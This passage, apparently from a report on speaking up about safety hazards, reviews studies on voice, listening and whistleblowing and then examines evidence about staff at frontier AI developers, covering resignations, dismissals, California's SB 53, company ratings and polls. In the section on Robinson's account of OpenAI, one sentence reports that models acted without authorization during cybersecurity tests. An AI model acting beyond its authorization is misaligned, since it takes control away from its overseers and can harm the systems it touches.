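Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Speaking up to prevent harm*, counted 256 proposed influences on speaking up in 48 articles. Few experiments have tested whether changing one of these influences changes what people do.

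The 2021 plank experiment tested three possible influences on speaking up: a photograph of the hazard, a writing task about being responsible for an outcome, and a remark by the assistant. Only the remark directly affected what concerned participants said. The assistant told some participants to feel free to express their opinions and others to keep their opinions to themselves or risk a smaller payment. The encouraged group used about four more words from a list of safety-related words than the discouraged group. The average across all participants was 17. The writing task didn't make people feel more responsible, so the experiment didn't properly test whether responsibility matters.

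A difference of four words is modest, and the word list is crude because it includes "to", "for" and "you", so a participant who talks a lot can score well without warning anyone. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the difference may come from the threat rather than the encouragement. In an earlier experiment with the plank, the assistant hinted to some participants that criticism would be unwelcome. This made no significant difference, but only 69 people took part.

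A trial with medical students found a much larger effect. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had a senior surgeon either encourage or discourage students before a simulated operation, during which the surgeon made a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82 percent spoke up, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged ones. This trial had no neutral group either, but it is closer to an engineer's situation because the surgeon had real authority in the students' profession.

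Encouragement may also lead people to warn earlier. Of the 187 participants in the plank study who spoke up, 104 waited until the assistant was about to walk across or was already doing so. Encouraged participants were more likely to speak at the beginning, when the footbridge was still only an idea. Timing matters even more in engineering, where a tester's warning about an unreliable sensor may take the company an afternoon to deal with at the design review but a month just before release.

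### Psychological safety and the trouble with counting reports

A single remark can do little for a team whose members have seen a colleague suffer for raising a problem. Psychological safety lasts longer because it is a belief the whole team shares.

The organizational psychologist Amy Edmondson made the concept of psychological safety widely known with a 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing mistakes, and teams that did more of this also performed better. Confidence in the team's abilities didn't predict learning once she controlled for psychological safety. The study covered one company at one point in time, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

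She had come to the subject in the 1990s, when she compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found, contrary to her expectation, that units with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. An observer who didn't know the error figures visited the units and judged how open they were, and the more open units also tended to have more recorded errors.

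Eight units is a small sample, but the problem is general. Suppose one team makes 20 errors a month and reports 16 of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10. A manager who looks only at the reports will praise the second team, which makes twice as many errors, and may teach the first to report less. A rise in hazard reports after a company starts encouraging them is therefore often good news, but it could mean either more hazards or more willingness to report them. To tell which, the company needs a second measure that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as an independent audit of a sample of the work.

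Research on psychological safety in software teams has mostly looked at outcomes other than speaking up about hazards. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 112 studies published since 2006. The studies mainly link psychological safety with productivity, software quality, innovation and satisfaction, and they list leadership problems, workload and poor communication among the barriers to it. Manzoor and colleagues found many suggestions for improving psychological safety but little evidence on whether they work or whether their effects last.

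A catalogue like this lists what researchers have studied but doesn't measure how strong the effects are. Its search terms also included topics such as productivity and knowledge sharing but not hazards, incidents or accidents, so it could easily have missed research on whether developers report dangers. Team members can be comfortable admitting bugs to one another and still never ask whether the product might hurt someone. Better software quality helps somewhat with system safety, but a program can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous.

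### Whose support counts

An engineer may trust her team, her manager and her company to different degrees. *Change-oriented safety behavior in high reliability organizations*, a master's thesis by Engemann (2017), combined 41 papers on hazardous workplaces to compare support from these three sources. Support from the organization had a corrected correlation of 0.79 with safety behaviour, compared with 0.55 for leaders and 0.46 for peers. Engemann had expected leaders to matter most.

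This seems to conflict with Zohar and Luria's finding that a company's climate works entirely through the climate of each group. The 0.79 is suspiciously high, since it would mean that one questionnaire score accounts for 62 percent of the variance in another. Engemann combined speaking up with other behaviour, such as following safety rules, so her figures don't measure speaking up alone. All her studies were field studies rather than experiments, so the link may arise because people who speak up come to see their employer as supportive.

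In her breakdown by type of support, leaders' support for learning, feedback and improvement correlated with safety behaviour at 0.57, while their support for following safe procedures correlated at 0.01. The figures for peers were similar, although only four samples covered peers' support for procedures. If these results hold up, a manager who insists on completed checklists may get them without hearing about the hazards they leave out.

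### Being heard

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) tested the idea, often repeated after accidents, that someone's silence was to blame. They used transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, an unusually good source because the recordings capture what people said in real danger and don't rely on memory. The researchers marked each remark that raised a hazard and looked at how others responded in the next three turns of conversation.

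Crew members had spoken up in all but two of the accidents. In one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the plane was losing airspeed, while the rest of the crew were looking for a light on the ground. In another, the first officer said the plane looked too high for the runway, and the captain answered, "Now it's okay." Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. Where listening was poor, junior members also raised fewer hazards, though listening accounted for less than 5 percent of the differences between flights. Poor listening was also weakly associated with worse damage to the plane.

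The transcripts can't show how often speaking up prevents an accident, because they cover only accidents and leave out the flights that a warning saved. Suppose 1,000 crews meet a hazard and 990 speak up, which cuts their risk of an accident from 50 percent to 5 percent. About 50 of those crews will still have an accident, as will about 5 of the 10 that stay silent. Someone who studied only the accidents would find that crews had spoken up in about nine out of ten, even though warnings had prevented more than 400 others.

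A single remark about any hazard also counted as speaking up, even if a first officer mentioned the weather and kept quiet about the fuel. This may be why the recordings contain so little complete silence, even though aircrew say they hold back half the time. The danger was also more obvious on most of these flights than in the situations aircrew remember.

Listening well to a concern often didn't prevent an accident. In 82 of the accidents, every recorded response to a concern was favourable. On one military flight, the co-pilot pointed out a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew didn't react in time and 24 people died. On another flight, the crew understood that their engines were failing but could do nothing about the ice that had damaged them.

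From the early 1980s, airlines introduced crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen. Noort and colleagues found that in accidents after 1981, crews listened better but devoted less of their conversation to hazards. Both changes appeared only at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of inequality between ranks. The decline in talk about hazards could mean that the training failed, but it could also result from the training's success. If warnings now prevent more accidents, a larger share of the remaining crashes will be flights on which nobody saw the danger in time.

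The same group has since looked more closely at listening. Their university, LSE in London, reports that they used 45 flight-deck transcripts to develop a method for classifying how people respond to a concern. The method distinguishes listeners who engage with it, for instance by questioning or acting on it, from those who don't. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, argue for measuring what listeners do with a concern instead of their attitudes, which makes sense because most managers would say they welcome bad news. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, applied the method to 412 incidents and found that good listening helped teams regain an accurate picture of their situation, which made the incidents less severe.

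A workplace probably does become safer when more people speak up about hazards, but only if somebody has to respond. A manager can tell a tester that she is free to object, thank her for reporting that a pump froze, and still ship it that afternoon. A manager who has to answer her objection must find out why the pump froze or explain why it doesn't matter.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure of this kind. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, and a senior manager must give a decision in writing. An objection therefore can't lapse because everyone was busy, though the manager can still reject it and an organization can turn written answers into a formality. A company could test the idea by requiring written answers from the release managers of randomly chosen teams, then comparing those teams with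 the others on the share of raised hazards that were fixed or ruled out before release.

### What software engineers can do about a concern

Software engineers' managers often have no interest in preventing the harm an engineer is worried about that is comparable to a pilot's obvious interest in avoiding a crash. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and most of the interviewees worked outside the largest technology companies.

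The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only a few people described faults that could injure someone, so the survey covers much more than system safety. Its participants were volunteers who had already noticed a problem, so it can't show how many engineers have such concerns.

The interviews are still useful for comparing how employers respond. One engineer found an error in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-known crane accidents had happened recently, and the company investigated at once and corrected the data. On another job, the same engineer objected that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance, including flood insurance, and suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.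 He was just as willing to speak up both times, but the responses differed because the crane company was already worried about crane accidents, while the insurance client did not want to solve the problem he had found.

Widder and colleagues found that the size of the concern mattered too. A bug is fairly easy to raise, because fixing it usually helps the product, but a concern about the whole product is much harder to raise. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

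Engineers tried many ways around this. One who was worried about facial recognition software persuaded his managers to build a less intrusive version by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. Others asked for a different project, did the work badly on purpose, or left. Resigning sometimes stopped a project that depended on the person who left. But one contractor who turned down a job wished he had taken it and done it badly, after the company hired someone else.

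Open refusal occasionally worked. An engineer working on hospital software thought rushing out an update would endanger patients, and told his manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

Few people can afford to risk their jobs by speaking up. Respondents said that savings, low debt, help from parents and having no dependents made it easier to act, and that having to provide for a family made it harder. One had recently received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the salary. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie them to an employer, must quickly find another job or leave the country if they lose theirs. Seniority made it easier to move to another project, which ended the engineer's own involvement, but the original project usually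 continued.

It is hard to judge engineers by whether they speak up, because two people may be equally worried about the same fault, and the one with a mortgage and a temporary visa may reasonably say less. A company that relies on courage will hear mostly from people who can afford to lose their jobs, and they may not be the ones who know most about the hazard.

Friendly managers don't necessarily make it easier to speak up. Some respondents found it easier to raise concerns with a client or boss they trusted, but others found it harder to disappoint someone they liked. One said that working remotely helped because he cared less what his manager thought. Megan Reitz, a researcher at Oxford's business school who studies speaking up, says in The Irish Times' *Perils of speaking up at work too often deter staff from voicing* (2024) that even friendly bosses may not know that their staff find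 them hard to approach.

### Going outside, and what follows

Going outside the organization is rare, and it usually means someone inside failed to listen, because most whistleblowers try to raise the problem internally first. One engineer in the survey collected documents about a planned system he thought would break the law and intended to take them to the FBI, but never did.

The gap between intending to report and reporting is also a problem for research. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they had done so.

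The difference probably has several causes. People risk nothing by saying they would report, so their answers can reflect their values without being swayed by a mortgage or a frightening boss. The wrongdoing in a questionnaire is usually clear, while a real engineer may be only 60 percent sure that the test data are false. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because few people ever blow the whistle, and a rare yes-or-no event can't correlate as strongly with a personality score as a five-point scale can. A staff survey in which 90 percent say they would report a serious hazard is weak evidence that they will. The password experiments showed the same kind of gap.

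According to Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, retaliation depends more on a whistleblower's surroundings than on her personal characteristics, as one would expect, since other people decide whether to retaliate. Rehg and colleagues (2008) studied staff at an American military base and found that both men and women reported more retaliation when they lacked support from others. An engineer therefore can't count on her conscientiousness or excellent record to protect her if her managers unite against her.

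The rate of retaliation is hard to estimate because employers rarely admit to it and employees may mistake an ordinary bad review for it. In a 2010 U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought others knew they had reported wrongdoing said they had faced threats or reprisals, about the same proportion as in 1992.

Retaliation can also be too informal for any rule to cover. An interviewee in the study by Widder and colleagues had asked his foreign aid organization to spend more on checking the employers in a job-matching app or slow the project down. A director told him that his contract protected him from being fired, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over.

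Anonymity offers some protection, but only if the people in power don't try to identify who complained. According to the Irish Times, Barclays chief executive Jes Staley tried to identify a whistleblower at the bank in 2016. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job.

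## What is known about staff at frontier AI developers

Most of the public evidence about staff at frontier AI developers comes from people who signed a letter, resigned or lost their jobs, and they may differ from the thousands of colleagues who did none of these things. As of December 2026, no representative safety-climate survey of these staff seems to be public. A good study would survey a random sample of employees at each company about how much priority their managers give to safety, then compare the answers with records such as delayed releases.

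Contracts and laws are the most reliable evidence, since anyone can read what they require, but they don't show how people behave. Named employees can describe what they saw, but not how many colleagues agree with them. Ratings of companies mostly measure written policies. Polls of anonymous "AI workers" are the weakest evidence, because the respondents may never have worked at a frontier developer.

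### Contracts and the law

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign away their right to criticize it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the agreements would have applied indefinitely and covered even publicly known facts, and that employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

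Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement, risked about $2 million in equity, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI whistleblowers. Most people would presumably have signed, so the silence of those who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they were satisfied. An increase in public criticism since then might likewise only mean that former staff are freer to talk.

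Companies' internal rules for raising concerns are harder to judge, because many developers have kept theirs private. Of the companies assessed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only OpenAI had a fully public whistleblowing policy in July 2025, and it published the policy only after the press exposed its restrictions on criticism. OpenAI (2026) describes a revised version that protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. However, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The same article reports that Anthropic planned to publish its own policy without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal.

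California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives some employees rights they can enforce in court. As passed, it forbids frontier developers from punishing them for reporting that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter. These updates make a concern harder to ignore, like the nuclear regulator's written answers to dissenting staff, although a company can still send an update with very little information.

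The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These provisions don't protect an engineer who works on making training faster and happens to notice a hazard, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation. The law also defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who finds a frozen reading in a model's safety monitor may not know whether it could lead to harm on that scale.

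### What staff have said in public

Employees of frontier developers have criticized the industry's approach to safety in public many times since early 2024:

- March 2024: A report that the US government had commissioned described serious worries among staff at leading AI companies. A co-author said the level of concern "is difficult to overstate", according to Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.
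- May 2024: Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals), resigned. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about serious risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.
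- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026).
- March 2026: Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her view that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.
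- July 2026: More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. This is probably the petition known as "pacing the frontier".
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and two colleagues who stayed endorsed some of his concerns.
- October 2026: David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI's safety team.

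These people didn't all have the same complaint. Hitzig, for example, objected to advertising, and we can infer little from that about how carefully her colleagues tested their models. Coxon's and Robinson's accounts are more useful here because they describe how staff think and work.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the views of Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, teaching staff about the risks might change behaviour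 at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where the problem would be incentives. His comparison is one person's impression, though he had worked at both companies.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that employees' concern increases with seniority. At NASA and in the California hospitals, senior people were less worried than those below them, so it would be valuable to test his remark with a survey.

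These posts are good evidence that some Anthropic staff can speak up, because people who feared their employer would be unlikely to say publicly that it has no plan for such a problem. But both men lead safety teams, and their posts don't show whether a junior engineer could tell a manager that tomorrow's release isn't ready.

Hubinger's decision to stay also shows why resignations are a poor measure of who takes safety seriously. He and Coxon agreed about much of the danger, but Coxon resigned while Hubinger kept working on alignment. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risk that lasted for days after Coxon's resignation. Either choice could be a serious attempt to reduce the danger, but someone could also leave for better pay or stay for the shares.

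### Robinson's account of OpenAI and the company's reply

Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI releases its models. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its preparedness framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

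He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. He did not blame the staff, though. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices".

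Robinson thought the workplace mattered more than the person, as most of the older research also suggests. He described production pressure in particular, saying the company sprinted from one launch to the next. But he was using his own judgement of how much care was enough, and a colleague who had watched the same 12 launches might have disagreed.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This has some support, since Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Robinson could still be right, because a company can stop for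 an incident it has noticed and still move too fast to notice the next one. But the steps to pause training do show that OpenAI sometimes accepts delay, which is part of taking safety seriously.

### Why signatures and resignations are not a sample

If 20,000 people could have signed the July 2026 letter, the 1,300 who did would be 6.5 percent of them. The others may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked petitions or never seen the letter. The signatures therefore show the minimum number of employees willing to ask for these tools, but not what most staff think. Signing is also only loosely related to daily safety work, since an engineer who signs a petition may still skip a test.

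Public resignations are an unreliable way to compare companies because staff may criticize more where they feel freer to do so. Comparing hospital units by their reported drug errors has the same problem. Anthropic had received little public criticism of this kind before Coxon resigned. Its staff may have had fewer complaints, or those who joined because they trusted its approach may have been reluctant to give up on it.

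The record also misses people who leave quietly and those who stay because they need the salary or hope to change the company from inside. Contented employees rarely write essays about their employer's safety practices, and when they do, readers may suspect them of doing public relations. As a result, the record consists largely of critics' accounts, whatever the usual view inside these companies.

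### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers for violating its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say what the information was.

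Three employees whom OpenAI fired had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

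OpenAI has a legitimate safety reason to keep some information secret, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, because it could help an attacker. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to remove its critics, and the public facts don't rule out either explanation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought the kind of information was crucial. In 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on Robinson's resignation, he says that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that OpenAI had revealed too little to justify such a drastic step. Disclosing a model's code is very different from disclosing a test result that suggests the model is dangerous.

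The dismissals could discourage other staff even if they were fair. Employees who don't know what the three shared can't tell what they are allowed to share themselves, so the cautious ones may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether. SB 53 probably wouldn't reassure them, because it doesn't protect people who disclose information to outside safety organizations.

### Pay and leverage

Equity gives employees a reason to keep quiet, especially if they would lose unvested shares by leaving. But some staff are so hard to replace that they can risk objecting. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition between companies has driven pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

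OpenAI's researchers seem to have influenced its politics. After some of them publicly criticized a political group that supports the AI industry, Greg Brockman, the company's president, cancelled a further $25 million donation he had planned to make to the group. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped bring about this change. The company says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources also mention the growing political backlash against AI. These explanations are compatible, since executives who already expect regulation have less reason to fight their own scientists over it.

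It's less clear that this leverage makes the models safer. Companies make political donations and support bills in public, where a researcher's complaint can embarrass them. But teams usually decide internally whether to run another week of tests, and Curi gives no example of researchers getting a release delayed. The leverage also belongs to a small elite. An engineer who maintains testing software may be just as worried as a famous scientist but much easier to replace.

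Owning shares may make employees freer to raise concerns but also less willing to accept delays. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a stake of 0.001 percent is worth $15 million. An employee who can sell such a stake no longer needs her salary, and the software engineers interviewed by Widder and colleagues said that savings made it easier to act on a concern. But while she holds the shares, she has a financial reason to want the next model released without delay.

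After Robinson's essay appeared, some commenters demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. They meant this as an insult, but the information would be useful to researchers. If most public critics are rich, their colleagues may be staying silent more because they need the income than because they agree with the company.

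### How many people work on safety

There are few reliable counts of safety staff, which might otherwise be a simple measure of a company's commitment. In August 2024, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) from about 30 to about 16. The industry-wide total fell by less, since some of those who left, including Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, went to Anthropic.

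OpenAI has also reorganized its safety teams repeatedly. Gizmodo reports that the company lost Leike's "superalignment" team in 2024 and disbanded a "mission alignment" team in February 2026. In July 2026 its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left during a wider change of leadership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

Such changes are hard to interpret. When OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, it said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. If a company really moves specialists into its product teams, its dedicated safety staff shrinks while the amount of safety work stays the same, or grows because more engineers come to see the work as theirs. But when the head of safety changes often, each new one has to find out which hazards the last one was worried about, and an engineer with a concern may no longer know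 whom to tell.

### Ratings of companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety for its *AI Safety Index*. No company scored higher than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic again had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the French company Mistral came last.

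The grades rest mainly on public policies, research, reporting, company disclosures and a survey the institute sends to the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and the last three were the only companies with failing grades. They may well be less careful than the others, but the panel can't give a company credit for a whistleblowing procedure the panel doesn't know about. Axios also notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, which may make them harsher graders but wouldn't necessarily change the ranking.

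Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, including whether a company has a strong risk culture and a culture of speaking up. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that doesn't mention speaking up gets few points for it, even if engineers at the company often challenge their managers.

AIWI found that five of six companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies, but said it was judging transparency and not the quality of the policies, the culture or any past retaliation. A written policy may have little effect on behaviour, as with the startup checklists at Texas City. Ratings like these show which protections a company has promised its staff, and they give it a reason to promise more.

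### Polls and the missing survey

In an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, 82 percent of "AI workers" said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent said they feared an industry blacklist and 40 percent said they feared losing equity (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

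The poll can't be used to describe frontier developers, because "AI workers" could include people who sell chatbots as well as people who train models. The question also covers more than safety, since doubts about an accuracy figure in a sales presentation would count. The result looks dramatic partly because it counts anyone who has ever kept quiet. An engineer who has ten concerns and independently keeps quiet about each with a probability of 16 percent has an 83 percent chance of doing so at least once.

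A more relevant survey, by AIWI and Coventry University, is under way. It invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymously about their awareness of concerns, the barriers to speaking up, and how their companies evaluate the concerns they receive. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't intend to compare companies. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. Its organizers promise to collect no metadata but also say that they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction might deter the careful engineers they want to hear from.

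The larger difficulty is that staff choose whether to respond to a survey. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its safety practices. If 30 percent of the worried employees respond but only 5 percent of the others do, 60 of the 100 respondents will be worried, although only 20 percent of all staff are. If fear keeps worried employees from responding, so that 3 percent of them respond compared with 10 percent of the others, only about 7 percent of respondents will be worried. A company could largely avoid this problem by letting outside researchers draw a random sample from its staff list, giving people working time to respond, and allowing the researchers to publish the results and the response rate.

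## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

Hardly any of the older studies included people who train frontier AI models. A finding from those studies probably carries over if its cause is present at AI companies, its mechanism doesn't depend on a condition that is missing there, and the behaviour the researchers measured is of the same kind as the behaviour at issue there.

Zohar found that weekly feedback to supervisors got more factory workers to wear earplugs. This finding carries over only partly to AI developers. They also have supervisors who could receive similar feedback, but the method depends on everyone recognizing the safe action, and a research team may not agree on what that is. Wearing earplugs is also a much smaller step than delaying a release.

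| Finding | Carries over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure crowds out voluntary safety work | Likely | AI companies also have launch dates and rivals |
| Developers attempt safety work when someone assigns it | Likely, for hazards someone can name | The experiments used software developers |
| People underestimate rare dangers they haven't experienced | Likely | The arithmetic is the same in every industry |
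| A warning needs a listener who has to respond | Likely | Managers can overrule engineers here too |
| Supervisors shape a team's norms | In part | Nobody agrees on what is safe enough |
| Practice works better than lectures | In part | Experts dispute the worst hazard |
| Fear keeps people quiet | In part | Some staff can easily find another job |
| Meeting the people affected increases effort | Doubtful | A future catastrophe has no victims to meet |
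| A good climate goes with fewer injuries | Doubtful | The danger is mostly to the public |

### Findings that probably carry over

Production pressure passes all three checks. Robinson described such pressure at OpenAI, and Boeing's engineers made design decisions much like those that AI engineers make. But the size of the effect may not carry over. An injury rate 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that only just met their profit forecasts doesn't show how many safety tests an AI company would skip to meet a launch date.

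Some staff at AI companies joined because they feared AI, and they may think the safest course is for a careful company to stay ahead of careless ones. Boeing did not have this complication, and Thiokol's managers had no reason to think that launching Challenger would make spaceflight safer. But an AI engineer may skip a test for what she sincerely considers a safety reason, because she believes a two-week delay would help a more reckless rival. She could be right, though the belief is also convenient because it rarely conflicts with the launch date. If she is mainly worried about the rival, she should welcome a delay that applies to every company. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development may think this way, although signing a letter is easier than delaying one's own project.

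The password experiments are close to AI work because the participants were writing software. Checking whether a model saw the test questions during training is as easy to assign as storing passwords securely. An instruction to make sure the model isn't dangerous is much harder to act on, so assigning safety tasks should help mainly with hazards that someone has already identified.

Learning about rare events from experience is probably even harder in AI. Suppose a company has released 30 models without a catastrophe. Its engineers have only seen releases go well, but by the usual 95 percent standard, this record is compatible with a risk of up to about 10 percent per release. That calculation also assumes that every release is equally risky, but each new model can usually do more than the last.

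Engineers' need for someone who has to respond to their concerns should also carry over, and the software industry already has a way to meet it. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Leaders agree in advance on how much a service may fail, an allowance called its error budget. Once the service has used up its budget, new features have to wait, so an engineer doesn't have to persuade leaders on launch day. Leaders can often override the rule, but the discipline makes this deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

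An error budget would be harder to set up for catastrophic risk than for outages. Outages are frequent and easy to count, and they cost the company money immediately. Nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened, and companies don't agree on how much risk is acceptable.

### Findings that carry over in part

This lack of an agreed standard also weakens the findings on team norms. The shuttle's engineers could measure erosion in fractions of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none. The closest equivalent at an AI company is its own safety policy, which it can rewrite. A supervisor can still show her team that tests matter, but if the policy loosens as fast as the team's practices do, nobody will see a gap between them.

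AI may also reduce the daily contact through which people learn what their colleagues value. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee recalls colleagues helping each other with small tasks, such as getting a script to run. Claude, the company's AI model, is faster, but the employee calls each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". This is one person's impression. If the experience is common, supervisors and teammates may have less influence than they had in Zohar's factories.

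Safety training is harder to carry over to AI developers because experts disagree about the worst hazard. Everyone agrees that a frozen pressure reading is a fault, so an instructor can simulate one in a practice session, but there is no such agreement about AI escaping human control. Hubinger fears that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Kroll and colleagues reject "risk from AI" as a hazard in itself, and think that concern about hypothetical future systems distracts people from how harm arises in real ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk.

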